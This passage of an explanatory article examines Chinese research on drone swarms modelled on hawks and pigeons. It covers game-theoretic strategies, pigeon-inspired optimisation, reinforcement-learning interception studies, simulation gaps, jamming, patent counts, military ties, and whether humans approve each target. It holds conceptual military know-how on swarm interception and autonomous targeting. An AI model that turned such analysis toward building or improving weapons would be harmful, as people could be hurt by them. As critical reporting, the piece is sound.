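1p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p, against an attack from the south

Raising p helps the defenders in the north and hurts them in the south, so their worst case is best when they do equally well in both. That happens at p = 1/2, where they stop 1.5 attackers on average, whichever way the attack comes.

By the same calculation, attackers who come from the north with probability q lose an average of 1 + 2q drones if the defenders gather in the north and 2 − 2q if the defenders gather in the south. These losses are equal at q = 1/4, where the attackers again lose 1.5 drones on average. They mostly avoid the north because they lose the most drones there if the defenders guess correctly. The value of the game is 1.5, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

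This guarantee depends on the numbers in the table. If the defenders would stop only two attackers in the north instead of three, choosing each side half the time would guarantee stopping an average of only 1, while gathering in the north two-thirds of the time would guarantee 1.33. The guarantee also fails if the attackers can come from the east, because the table has no column for that.

If each of 50 drones could choose between just two actions, one side would have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, too many for any computer to list in a table. For large swarms, the engineers therefore have to decide beforehand which few strategies to compare.

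### How pigeon-inspired optimisation searches

When each side has two choices, algebra is enough to find the probabilities. For larger tables in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds them exactly. Lei and Duan calculate a separate payoff matrix for each side, so the two sides can value the same outcome differently. Such games can be much harder to solve exactly, so the two researchers search for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

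To search for an equilibrium, a program needs a score that measures how far a guess is from one. A common score adds up what each side could gain by switching strategy, and it is zero at an equilibrium. Suppose the defenders in the example gather in the north 80% of the time and the attackers come from there 50% of the time. The defenders stop 1.8 attackers on average. They could raise that to 2 by always gathering in the north, and the attackers could cut it to 1.2 by always coming from the south. The possible gains are 0.2 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8.

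Duan and a colleague published pigeon-inspired optimisation in 2014 as a general search method. Each "pigeon" is a guess at the answer and has nothing to do with an attacking drone. In the first stage, which the inventors compare to a pigeon using the sun and the Earth's magnetic field, every guess moves towards the best one so far:

new step = old step × shrinking factor + random number × (best guess − current guess)

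In the second stage, the program repeatedly discards the worse half of the guesses and moves the rest towards their average position, giving better guesses more weight. The researchers compare this stage to a pigeon recognising landmarks near home.

Four pigeons search for the defenders' best p in the north-south example. For simplicity, they start at rest and the random number is always 1/2.

| First guess for p | Attackers stopped in the worst case | Second guess | Attackers stopped in the worst case |
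|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The program now drops 0.35 and 0.75. It moves the other two numbers halfway towards their weighted average of about 0.53, which puts them at 0.56 and 0.49. Choosing 0.49 guarantees 1.46 stopped attackers, close to the true best of 1.5. More rounds would normally get closer, but the method isn't certain to reach the exact answer.

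A harder problem can have several good answers surrounded by worse ones. If all the pigeons head for the best guess so far, they may gather around a fairly good answer and miss a better one elsewhere. Engineers call this getting trapped in a local optimum, and "competitive learning" is meant to make it less likely.

One of the methods Lei and Duan use for comparison is competitive particle swarm optimisation, in which the program pairs up guesses at random. The worse guess in each pair "learns" by moving towards the better one, which stays where it is. If the program pairs 0.1 with 0.9, the guess at 0.1 moves towards 0.9 even though 0.6 is the best guess overall. Because the guesses don't all move towards the same one, they stay spread out for longer. Lei and Duan's "enhanced competitive learning" probably builds on this idea. They report that their method beat ordinary pigeon-inspired optimisation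 and three kinds of particle swarm in simulations.

Beihang University's May 2021 application uses competitive learning to decide which drone should attack which opponent. The engineers write a cost function, a formula that gives bad assignments a high value, and the program searches for an assignment with a low value. Each pigeon in this search represents a complete plan, such as "drone 1 attacks enemy 4, drone 2 attacks enemy 1, and so on."

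The learning lasts only as long as the search. Once the program has its plan, it can delete all the pigeons and start from new guesses at the next decision. A trained neural network stores what it learned from earlier fights in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and uses those weights in new fights. The May 2021 application has "competitive learning" in its title, though, which a journalist could easily take for machine learning. If the April 2024 patent has similar wording, that would explain why the Journal wrote "trained".

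### Drones that do learn from experience

Other Chinese teams do use reinforcement learning for this kind of fight. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Attention-driven Reinforcement Learning for Cross-scenario Cooperative Interception*, trained 20 simulated missiles to stop ten drones from reaching a target area. A neural network receives data on the missile, its teammates and the enemy, and outputs how the missile should accelerate and turn. The missile gets a large reward for destroying a drone and a small penalty for every time step. A second network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the training program adjusts the first network to favour actions with high estimates.

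Training ran for up to 3,000 fights of at most 1,200 steps each. The engineers wrote the rewards but did not program any interception manoeuvres. The attacking drones also learned, and the team saved versions of them from different stages of training so that the missiles faced varied opponents. SavvyMonk's claim that hawk and dove drones taught each other in continuous simulation sounds much more like this work than like anything in the Beihang abstracts.

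Wu and colleagues then tested the trained missiles, without retraining them, in fights with fewer defenders. They ran 100 fights in each condition and counted a success only when the missiles destroyed all ten drones. The last column shows the results for a simpler version of reinforcement learning, used for comparison.

| Missiles against drones | Success rate | Average drones destroyed | Success rate of the simpler version |
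|---|---|---|---|
| **20 against 10** | 97% | 9.97 | 93% |
| **15 against 10** | 95% | 9.91 | 91% |
| **10 against 10** | 34% | 8.81 | 4% |

With ten missiles, the defence still destroyed almost nine drones on average but failed in two-thirds of the fights. Halving the defence would make the task harder for any method, so poor learning doesn't explain the whole drop. The simpler version did much worse in the same fights, which suggests that much of the result depends on how the engineers set up the training.

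The missiles' success rate also fell to 40% when the enemy drones flew twice as fast, and to 64% when they started in an unfamiliar formation, with groups of three, three and four. The simpler version never succeeded against that formation. Against the hardest of three unfamiliar enemy strategies, however, the missiles still won 95% of the time.

Some teams use reinforcement learning for only part of the work. In *Scalable Pursuit–Evasion Game for Multi-Fixed-Wing UAV Based on Dynamic Target Assignment* (December 2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues first split a large fight into one-on-one contests by updating the value of each target as the fight goes on. Trained programs then choose the manoeuvres and keep each aircraft stable. The team reports high win rates in fights from three against three to 12 against 12. Tong and colleagues' grouping method divides the work in a similar way, but it uses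 a differential game to choose the hawks' moves.

Target assignment can also be learned. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* uses a neural network for the task that Duan's group handled with pigeon-inspired optimisation in 2021. *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits*, by Yang, Du and colleagues, a different team at Beihang, uses reinforcement learning for drones that surround a fleeing target among buildings that block their radio signals. A "trained" swarm from Beihang is therefore quite possible, but that team's work does not model hawks or pigeons.

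### Northwestern Polytechnical University's 100% kill rate

The Northwestern Polytechnical system from May 2026, HG-STR, more clearly uses machine learning. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) designed it for drones that have to find and attack targets despite unreliable radio links, and describe it in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*.

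Each drone represents its surroundings as a graph, in which linked points stand for drones, targets and areas to search. One neural network identifies the most important links, and a memory unit stores earlier observations so that a drone can still take account of a target after losing sight of it. The drones also learn which messages from their neighbours to focus on. A final network selects a target and sets how much of the drone's resources to commit.

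These networks need training before they can make useful decisions. Zhang and colleagues don't name the training method in their abstract, but they call the final network a "policy network", a standard term in reinforcement learning, and their paper cites several surveys of that field. They most likely used reinforcement learning, though they could instead have trained the network to imitate a slower planning program.

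The 100% figure comes from a simulated mission. According to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, ten drones covered an area of 100 by 100 kilometres and destroyed every target assigned to them. It doesn't mean that every shot hit or that the swarm would beat any opponent. The abstract describes moving targets but no opposing swarm, so the figure isn't comparable with the five hawks' victory over five pigeons.

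The abstract gives a 94% success rate when the drones' radio range is extremely short, but doesn't mention the 100% figure. It also reports a 37.14% improvement in task completion over traditional rules. If that is a relative increase, a swarm that completed 70% of its tasks under traditional rules would complete 96% with the paper's method.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when it comes from only a few runs. A swarm that wins 86% of its fights has about a 5% chance of winning 20 in a row.

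### Proofs, adaptability, computing and inspection

Calculated strategies have the strongest guarantees. In the north-south example, the defenders know they will stop 1.5 attackers on average, provided the table is right. Tong and colleagues' saddle point is a similar guarantee for drones that steer continuously. A pigeon search can miss the best answer, but engineers can check afterwards how much either side would gain by switching strategies. With a learned policy, they usually have to rely on tests like Wu and colleagues' 100 fights, which give little evidence of how the policy would perform against an enemy the testers didn't think of.

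Learning has an advantage when engineers can't list all the sensible moves beforehand. The program in the January 2021 application can recalculate its probabilities as the fight changes, but it can't use a strategy outside its list. Wu and colleagues criticise written rules for being rigid and optimisation for becoming too slow in large, changing fights, but their own results show that learned behaviour can also fail in new conditions. Tan and colleagues see poor transfer to new situations as a limit of current reinforcement learning.

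These methods can run on modest hardware. Wu and colleagues used a desktop computer with a single gaming graphics card, while Duan's team ran its 100-drone example on an ordinary processor. The methods differ more in when they do their computing. A learning system needs millions of simulated steps before its first real decision but then decides quickly, whereas a search computes during the fight. Zhang and colleagues report that HG-STR makes each decision in milliseconds, compared with seconds for a program that optimises the whole plan. IBTimes UK gives HG-STR's time as 6.6 milliseconds.

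That speed may not carry over to a small drone. According to SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026), Zhang's team lists flight tests on onboard computers with limited power as future work. Searches also aren't always slow, and a neural network saves little time on a problem as simple as pairing off 50 drones a side.

Engineers can inspect a short rule or a small payoff matrix directly. If the defenders keep gathering in the north when they shouldn't, someone can look up the number that draws them there and check where it came from. Neural networks are harder to check. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat* that the "black-box nature" of deep reinforcement learning makes its strategies difficult to interpret and trust. Zhang Dong, who led the work on HG-STR, co-wrote the paper.

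Networks can be partly understood, though. Wu and colleagues' system gives each enemy group a weight that shows how strongly a missile focuses on it. When they examined failed interceptions, they found that missiles had sometimes focused too heavily on one group. A formula with dozens of hand-chosen weights can also be hard to understand, even though every number is visible.

All of these methods can also depend on unrealistically good information. Li, Zhou and colleagues note in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit* that existing pursuit methods often use the simulator's true positions and so avoid dealing with uncertain sensors. A blurred camera image may cause trouble both for a drone that learned with perfect information and for one that uses a payoff matrix.

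### Could the missing patent describe real training?

The simulation could have used machine learning, because engineers can combine animal-inspired rules with reinforcement learning. The review *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* covers several ways to do this. In one, engineers write a rule based on an animal's behavior and use reinforcement learning to set its parameters.

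The toy pigeon that is pulled towards the base and pushed away from the hawk could be trained. Its programmers chose a push of 3, but a learning program could instead try different strengths over thousands of fights and keep those that got the most pigeons to the base. The pigeon would still follow a rule taken from biology, but it would be accurate to call it trained because the results of those fights would have determined how strongly it was pushed away from the hawk.

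The April 2024 patent should settle the question if someone finds it. A reward function, a number of training fights or a policy network would suggest reinforcement learning. A cost function followed by a pigeon search would mean that Duan's team was still using the approach from its 2021 applications.

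## What does a win in 5.3 seconds show?

The five-on-five result shows that one group of simulated drones can beat another under conditions the news coverage leaves out. The hawks may have won quickly because their tactics were excellent or because they started a few dozen metres from slow pigeons. Larger simulations and tests with real aircraft give a better idea of how hard the task is.

### The missing figures

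The April 2024 patent remains unidentified, so the drones' speeds, turning limits and starting distances, the capture distance, and the number of runs in the five-on-five fight are still unknown. It is also unclear how the pigeons could try to escape, whether they could fight back, what each drone knew about the others, and whether a hawk survived its own attack.

The 5.3 seconds could be the length of the fight in simulated time or the time the computer took to run the program. If the program moves every drone forward by a tenth of a second at a time, a 5.3-second fight takes 53 steps, whether the computer calculates them in a moment or an hour. Engineers also report how long their programs take to run, and that time would not measure the hawks' flying. The Journal's account, in which the hawks destroyed the pigeons "in 5.3 seconds", suggests simulated time. The figure could be an average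 over many fights or the time from a single one.

### How far apart were they?

If 5.3 seconds is simulated time, and a hawk closes on its pigeon at a steady speed, then

starting distance = closing speed × 5.3 + capture distance

Two drones flying towards each other at 20 metres per second each close the gap at 40 metres per second, so they cover 212 metres between them in 5.3 seconds. At 50 metres per second each, they cover 530 metres. A hawk chasing from behind closes the gap only at the difference between the two speeds.

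| | Starting distance with a 2-metre capture distance | With a 50-metre capture distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Head-on, 50 metres per second each** | 532 metres | 580 metres |
| **Head-on, 20 metres per second each** | 214 metres | 262 metres |
| **Hawk at 60 chasing a pigeon at 50** | 55 metres | 103 metres |
| **Hawk at 25 chasing a pigeon at 20** | 29 metres | 77 metres |

A win in 5.3 seconds therefore fits starting distances from 29 to 580 metres, and other speeds would widen the range. These distances apply only to the last pigeon to die, and the other four may have started much closer to a hawk.

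Suppose a program places the drones at random in a square 50 metres on a side and counts a capture when a hawk is within 20 metres of a pigeon. About a third of all hawk-pigeon pairs would start within capture distance, and most pigeons would start within reach of at least one hawk. Published simulations of drone pursuit use settings like these.

A short fight also gives the pigeons little chance to dodge. With the sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared used in earlier examples, a pigeon flying at 20 metres per second can turn by about 76 degrees in 5.3 seconds and end up 60 metres to one side of its original path. At 50 metres per second, it can turn by only 30 degrees. More agile pigeons could do better, but if these had similar limits, the test shows little about how the hawks would handle a long chase.

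The 5.3-second fight may not have tested much teamwork either. With five on each side, the simplest explanation for such a quick win is that each hawk caught the nearest pigeon. The harder parts of the method, such as switching targets or starting a second chase after a capture, matter more in a longer fight.

### One win and many wins

A single victory is weak evidence of a high win rate, because hawks that won only half their fights would still have an even chance of winning any one run. The evidence is weaker still if the win was picked from several runs. A method that wins one fight in ten has a 65% chance of winning at least once in ten runs, and an engineer who needs a clear example for a patent would naturally pick the win. That wouldn't be dishonest, because the example is there to illustrate the method.

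The comparisons with rival methods in *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* are better evidence than the 5.3-second win, even though the same team probably designed the attackers.

*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), from the American defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, makes a more careful comparison. It tests defenders' tactics in many simulated fights with random variations, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Some defenders use tactics from differential games, which treat the intruders as rational opponents. Others use baseline tactics, which plan the defenders' moves as a one-sided problem.

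Against intruders that could dodge, the baseline tactics stopped every intruder in an estimated 94.6% of fights, and the game tactics did so in 96.8%. Over 1,000 fights, failures would fall from 54 to 32, or by about 41%.

To check that this small difference wasn't luck, Allen used paired trials, which compare the two methods' results in matching fights. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs both methods win 928 times and both lose 14 times. Only one method wins in each of the other 58 pairs. If the game tactics win 40 of those and the baseline wins 18, the difference is unlikely to be luck. Allen's own analysis gives a 99.9% probability that the game tactics are better in this scenario.

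Allen's baseline won almost 95% of its fights without treating the intruders as players in a game. The Beihang fight may have been harder, but an ordinary method could easily have won it too. The game tactics also had their largest advantage against intruders that could dodge. If the Beihang pigeons barely dodged, mediocre hawks might have done about as well as good ones.

Allen's study is also a simulation. It covers target assignment and midcourse guidance, which steers a defender close to its opponent. It leaves out the final approach, which may have been most of the Beihang fight.

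### When the defenders don't know the target

Defending is easier when the defenders know what the attackers want to hit. In their 2025 hawk-rabbit paper, Yue and Zhang drop the assumption that the defenders know this.

Suppose two bases are 1,000 metres apart. An attacker flies at 20 metres per second along a path midway between them, and turns towards one base only when it is 200 metres short of the line joining them. It then has about 540 metres to go, which takes 27 seconds. A defender flying at 25 metres per second needs 40 seconds to reach that base if it was waiting at the other one, but only 20 if it was waiting halfway between them.

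The defenders in the hawk-rabbit game have to compare ranges of interception times, such as the earlier example of 12 to 20 seconds and 15 to 16 seconds. Yue and Zhang rank such ranges by combining two measures, the distance between them and the possibility that one will turn out lower. If every time within a range is equally likely, the first interception has only a 44% chance of being quicker, so the second is a slightly better choice.

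The program then assigns defenders in two stages. It first auctions the most threatening attackers, then assigns defenders to the rest with a greedy method, which repeatedly takes the best pairing still available. Greedy methods are fast but don't look ahead, and one would miss the worthwhile swap in the earlier auction example. The program therefore uses the more careful method on the attackers for which a mistake would do the most harm.

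Yue and Zhang report more efficient pursuit than in the hawk-pigeon game, and gains over an existing attack-defence strategy in interception time, use of resources and effectiveness. These results, also from simulations, show a weakness in assuming a known target, but they don't show that the hawks would do worse when guarding a single base.

### From the program to the air

In Inbox.lv's version, Justin Bradley cautions about getting such algorithms to work on real drones but doesn't name a particular obstacle. Perception and radio links are two obvious candidates. *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* also treats converting animal group behaviour into engineering models as difficult.

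*A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides a swarm fight into four tasks: assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intentions, planning the mission and choosing manoeuvres. The hawk-pigeon abstracts concentrate on the last two. A simulation can make the first two trivial if its programmers give the hawks the answers. The review lists incomplete information and practical application among the field's remaining challenges.

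**Finding and identifying the enemy.** On a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a drone half a metre wide and 200 metres away is fewer than five pixels wide. A hawk has to detect something that small and decide whether it is a pigeon, another hawk or a real bird. If it classifies each drone correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting all nine of the other drones right.

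A hawk acts on delayed information about a pigeon's position. The delay matters little while the pigeon flies straight, because the hawk can project the pigeon's path forward. If the pigeon starts to turn with an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the hawk's estimate is off by about 0.6 metres after half a second and 2.5 metres after a second. An error of 2.5 metres would be enough to miss if the capture distance were 2 metres, but it wouldn't matter if the distance were 50 metres.

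If 5% of radio messages are lost at random, the 20 messages that five hawks exchange in a round will all arrive only 36% of the time. The next round can make up for most of the losses, but two seconds of jamming would take up more than a third of a 5.3-second fight, and two hawks might spend that time chasing the same pigeon.

The interference a drone swarm faces depends on the type of aircraft. In a 2025 review, Zhao and Tong list Wi-Fi jamming and loss of positioning for the smallest drones, disrupted or obstructed links for multirotors, and radar jamming and deception for fixed-wing aircraft. Their remedies include switching between radio frequencies, focusing a signal into a beam and relaying messages through other aircraft. Jamming has been a cheap and reliable defence against drones for years, according to DroneXL.

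Bird-like rules could help here, since a drone that watches its neighbours doesn't need them to radio their positions. But it then needs better vision, so solving the radio problem this way may make the perception problem harder.

A steady wind carries hawks and pigeons equally, so it doesn't affect the chase between them, but it does change how long the pigeons take to reach the base. A pigeon that flies at 20 metres per second in still air would travel at 28 with an 8-metre-per-second tailwind, and would reach a base 280 metres away in 10 seconds instead of 14. Gusts are worse, because they can push two nearby drones in different directions, which could make them collide.

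Simulated drones can also pass through one another unless the programmers prevent it. Five hawks make ten pairs that could collide, so even a 2% risk for each pair would give an 18% chance of at least one collision if the risks were independent.

Suppose five hawks, each able to make only one capture, face five real attackers and five decoys that look identical. If the hawks pick different targets at random, they have a 1 in 252 chance of picking all five real attackers. A rule that favours the most vulnerable aircraft could do even worse, because a decoy may be slower or less agile than a real attacker.

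Defenders do not always win easily when numbers are equal. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, for example, ten missiles usually failed to destroy all ten drones. The Beihang hawks' capture of every pigeon could therefore be quite impressive if each hawk had only one chance, but much less so if hawks could miss and try again, or capture from far away.

### Eagle eyes

Duan recognises the perception problem and, according to Inbox.lv, talked in July about solving it by copying the eyes of eagles and fruit flies. The Journal published Bradley's caution months later, so Duan wasn't replying to it.

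An eagle has two small areas in each retina that give it sharp vision, while the rest of the retina covers a wide view. An engineer can imitate this with a wide-angle camera to search and a narrow-angle one to examine anything suspicious. If the narrow-angle camera spreads its 1,920 pixels across 6 degrees instead of 60, the drone 200 metres away covers about 46 pixels instead of five. That could be enough to tell what kind of aircraft it is.

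The narrow camera gives a sharper view, but at 200 metres it covers a strip only 21 metres wide, so a hawk has to examine widely spaced pigeons one at a time. At half a second each, five pigeons would take 2.5 seconds, almost half of the reported 5.3-second fight. Several hawks could finish sooner by dividing up the pigeons, but they would have to exchange their findings.

Duan's group has worked on this for years. The 2024 review by He and colleagues cites his 2021 book on eagle-eye vision and the group's papers on using such vision to take measurements during landing and to detect small targets at sea. Detecting small targets is closer to what a hawk needs, because the program must find a few meaningful pixels against a moving background. Landing is easier in one important way, because it doesn't involve a target that is trying to escape.

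This research addresses the right problem, but the abstracts of the hawk-pigeon papers don't mention eagle-like vision. There is no sign that the five hawks had to find their pigeons through simulated cameras.

### What has flown?

Groups of a hundred drones have flown together since at least October 2016, when three American F/A-18F fighters released 103 small Perdix drones, according to the table of US projects in He and colleagues' review. The Chinese demonstrations in 2026 involved more drones or more independent ones, but the published accounts don't describe one drone swarm fighting another.

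On 20 January 2026, four days before the Journal's article, Chinese state television showed a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. In the Asia Society's *PLA Watch*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) describe a system in which one soldier can control more than 200 drones. Algorithms divide the tasks, and the drones can switch between reconnaissance, diversion and attack.

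Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) adds that the drones were fixed-wing aircraft launched from several vehicles at once, and that the team had trained the swarm in both simulators and real flights. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said the team had also tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference. The algorithm lets a drone plan its own path and help the swarm search an area despite interference.

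That is stronger evidence about radio problems than anything in the Beihang abstracts, although neither account gives the strength of the interference or a success rate. The television report doesn't establish when the flights took place. Searching an area is also a different task from catching an aircraft that is trying to escape.

Earlier that month, the same broadcaster showed a Chinese navy unit practising against several real attack drones that flew very low towards targets at sea. According to Morris and colleagues, the defenders used missiles and other interception systems on ships. The exercise had attackers and defenders, like the Beihang simulation, but no drones modelled on hawks.

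The Atlas demonstration of 25 March 2026 showed the whole process of operating a swarm, starting with the launch vehicles. Liang reports that CETC, the state-owned company that warned against judging swarms by appearance, lists five capabilities that matter in combat, including survivability, situational awareness, and planning and decision-making. The five-on-five fight mainly concerns planning and decision-making.

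Smaller experiments more closely resemble a hawk catching a pigeon. In *Trajectory prediction and interception algorithm for large maneuvering multi-rotor UAV*, Sun, Bian and colleagues (2025) used one drone to intercept another. Their interceptor combines frequent but imprecise camera readings with less frequent but precise readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then predicts the intruder's path and steers to meet it.

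Sun and colleagues report locking on to intruders flying at 12 metres per second or more in over 90% of cases and intercepting them in over 85%. They used experiments and simulations, so real flights may account for only some of those figures. An 85% success rate is good for one interceptor, but if five hawks each had an independent 85% chance of catching their own pigeon, they would catch all five only 44% of the time.

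Several researchers at Beihang also work on catching intruding drones. *Countermeasures against uncooperative drones based on swarm encirclement* (2025) describes a formation that surrounds and captures an intruder. The program predicts the intruder's path with Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few points. Suppose an intruder is 20 metres east of its starting point after one second, and 39 metres east and 5 metres north of it after two. Extending the simplest such curve through these points puts the intruder 57 metres east and 15 metres north after three seconds. The formation uses the prediction to plan its route, tries to keep the intruder in view, and stretches or squeezes to pass through narrow gaps. The team tested this in simulated environments with obstacles, and the abstract doesn't mention a flight test.

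*Multicoper Interception Control subject to Line-of-Sight Constraint*, Yang's thesis from another Beihang group, studies how a multirotor can intercept another drone while staying within limits on its viewing angle. Moving points in a simulation don't have this difficulty. A multirotor tilts forward to accelerate, and a camera fixed to its body tilts with it. If the camera sees only 20 degrees above and below its centre, a 27-degree tilt would make it lose a target straight ahead at the same height, just as the chase began.

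None of the abstracts for the hawk-pigeon work, from Beihang University's January 2021 application to the 2024 paper by Tong and colleagues, mentions a flight test. The team could have tested the method in flight without publishing the results, particularly if the work had a military sponsor.

Duan's group has at least flight-tested another pigeon-inspired method. Xue and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Shen, Duan and Deng on the flight verification of a drone swarm that avoids obstacles as a pigeon flock does. The group therefore seems able to run a small hawk-pigeon test in which a few drones share their positions by radio and a close pass counts as a capture. This would check the steering, delays and collision avoidance, and leave the harder problem of recognising an enemy for later.

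## Does the work show that China is building such weapons?

China is building military drone swarms, but the evidence comes from other projects, such as CETC's Atlas launch system. The hawk-and-pigeon work shows that engineers at a university with close military ties study how swarms could fight. A paper or patent can't show whether anyone has used the method in a weapon.

### Beihang's ties to the military

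Beihang is one of seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which come under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry also oversees the defence industry. Northwestern Polytechnical University, home of the HG-STR swarm program, is another of the seven. The United States has restricted exports to Beihang since 2001. Curry reports, citing the Journal, that the seven universities are probably behind the recent surge in Chinese military patents.

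Beihang's military ties make it likely that the military would hear about a useful result from Duan's group. They are weaker evidence about any single project, because Beihang also does much civilian aerospace research.

The group's own wording is more specific. Its 2019 wolf application describes a method of "air combat", and in its January 2021 application one side tries to strike the other's base. The military meaning is clear in both cases. The word "confrontation" in these titles is more ambiguous and sounds more warlike in English than in Chinese, where the original term, *duikang*, is also the ordinary word for "adversarial" in machine learning.

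Beihang's partner on the 2023 hawk-pigeon paper, Peng Cheng Laboratory, is a state-backed laboratory that works mainly on computing and networks. A co-author from an arms manufacturer would link the work more closely to weapons. Duan's papers commonly credit public science funds such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research. This makes it less natural to read the work as part of a secret weapons programme, though a government can fund basic research with both deliveries and weapons in mind.

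The team also published the work where foreign engineers can read it. A military would have good reason to hide the exact rule its drones follow, because an enemy could exploit it. It would have less reason to hide the general approach, and engineers can publish a method while keeping the numbers used in a working version secret.

A method for stopping a coordinated group of attackers, and for handling dozens at a time, fits a military problem better than a civilian one. An airport or power station might also want drones that catch intruding drones, and the geometry of interception would be the same, but civilian sites mostly face one or two stray or hostile aircraft.

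### From a paper to a weapon

A contract would be much stronger evidence than a patent, because it would show that someone was paying to turn the method into equipment. China's military publishes some of its contracts, and CSET based one study on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. A notice that named Duan's group and a swarm-interception task would considerably strengthen the case that China is building weapons from this work, and a product manual that described the same scoring rule would be nearly conclusive.

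Companies already advertise swarm products. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that CETC claims one person can control 96 of its drones. CETC engineers said on state television that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a much smaller firm, offers a camera module that it says recognises targets for small attack drones. Hosford doesn't connect either product to Beihang.

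Similar claims from China's civilian sector suggest that the engineering is achievable. Hosford thinks they also make CETC's claims more credible, but one company's advertising is weak evidence that another's is true.

Outsiders have had trouble judging Chinese military AI for years. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found it hard to evaluate how sophisticated these systems were, and traced many supposedly "autonomous" weapons to China's existing strengths in drones and missiles. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found it hard to tell how far either the Chinese or the American military had got in developing and adopting AI.

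Chinese intentions are easier to document. In October 2024, according to Inbox.lv, a group of Chinese military theorists predicted that wars would be fought "with unmanned systems as the main combat force", mostly in swarms. They compared AI to gunpowder, which China invented but which many Chinese believe other countries used better as a weapon. The state-owned maker of China's armed "robot wolves" has said it is working on combining the packs with aerial swarms. Research on how swarms fight fits these plans well, whether or not the planners ever use the hawk-and-pigeon work itself.

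### What do 930 patent applications measure?

The Journal counted at least 930 Chinese swarm-intelligence applications since the start of 2022, against about 60 in the United States, or more than 15 to one.

The two numbers cover different sets of applications. According to Inbox.lv, the Chinese figure includes only those from defence contractors, military institutes and universities with military ties. The American figure appears to include every application published in the United States, whoever filed it. Chinese organisations filed at least ten of those 60, so DroneXL is wrong to credit them all to "U.S. engineers". If the American figure excluded the Chinese filings, the ratio would be at least 18 to one.

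So the gap in filings is real, and may be even wider than the headline suggests. What it says about weapons is another matter.

Some of the 930 applications may not be about groups of machines. Computer scientists use "swarm intelligence" for groups of cooperating machines, but also for a family of search algorithms that includes pigeon-inspired optimisation. A search for the phrase could therefore return an application that uses such an algorithm to plan one drone's route. The number of these among the 930 depends on how the Journal searched, which the retellings don't explain.

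Applicants can also split the same work into different numbers of patent applications. If a Chinese university filed separate applications for choosing a target, assigning defenders, steering and avoiding collisions, and an American company covered all four in one, the count would be four to one for the same invention. The two related applications that Duan's group published in 2021 would add two to such a count.

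Local governments in China long paid applicants to file patents, and universities counted patents when deciding promotions and reviewing projects. In 2021 the patent office ordered an end to payments for applications and told local governments to phase out the remaining subsidies by 2025. Many of the 930 applications therefore date from when these incentives were weakening but hadn't disappeared.

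Secrecy keeps an unknown number of inventions out of both countries' patent counts. The US government can order an inventor to keep an application secret, and thousands of such orders are in force. American applicants who don't file abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish their applications unless it grants a patent. A defence company may prefer not to file at all. China's most sensitive swarm work is probably missing from the 930 too, because the state can keep such patents off the public register.

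The publication delay also makes the Journal's count harder to interpret. Patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so one published in January 2022 could describe work from the middle of 2020, while most of those filed shortly before the count would be missing.

Analysts comparing countries often count only inventions that the applicant has sought to patent in several countries. Filing abroad costs more, so applicants tend to do it for inventions they think are valuable. That approach would suit medicines or phones better than weapons, though, since a university with a military sponsor may not want to sell its invention overseas.

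The 930 applications are decent evidence that China's defence researchers are putting a lot of effort into swarms. They don't show how many drones the military has, how well the drones fly together or whether anyone has trained to use them. The American Perdix swarm flew in 2016, years before the Journal's count begins.

### Who chooses the target?

In the Beihang model, a person could decide where the base is, when to launch the hawks and how they score their enemies. The program would then choose which aircraft to destroy, which hawk should do it and when to switch to another.

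Five captures in 5.3 seconds is about one a second. If a person took five seconds to look at each pigeon and approve its destruction, all five approvals would take 25 seconds. A pigeon flying at 20 metres per second would cover 500 metres in that time. Someone who could see the pigeons two kilometres away would have 100 seconds and could approve all five before the fight began. At 100 metres per second, the pigeons would cover the two kilometres in 20 seconds, which is too short for all five approvals.

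Approving each hawk's target in advance would soon stop working well, because the hawks switch targets during the fight, as both did in the toy round. A person could approve all the attackers as a group and let the hawks divide them up. The machine would then set the order of the captures, but the person would still have decided which aircraft to destroy.

Another arrangement gives the person a stop button. Engineers call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the weapon can't act without approval. If a supervisor needed three seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, more than half of a 5.3-second fight would already be over.

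Handing over this kind of decision isn't new. Since about 1980, navies have had guns that can automatically fire at incoming missiles, because the crew might have only seconds to react.

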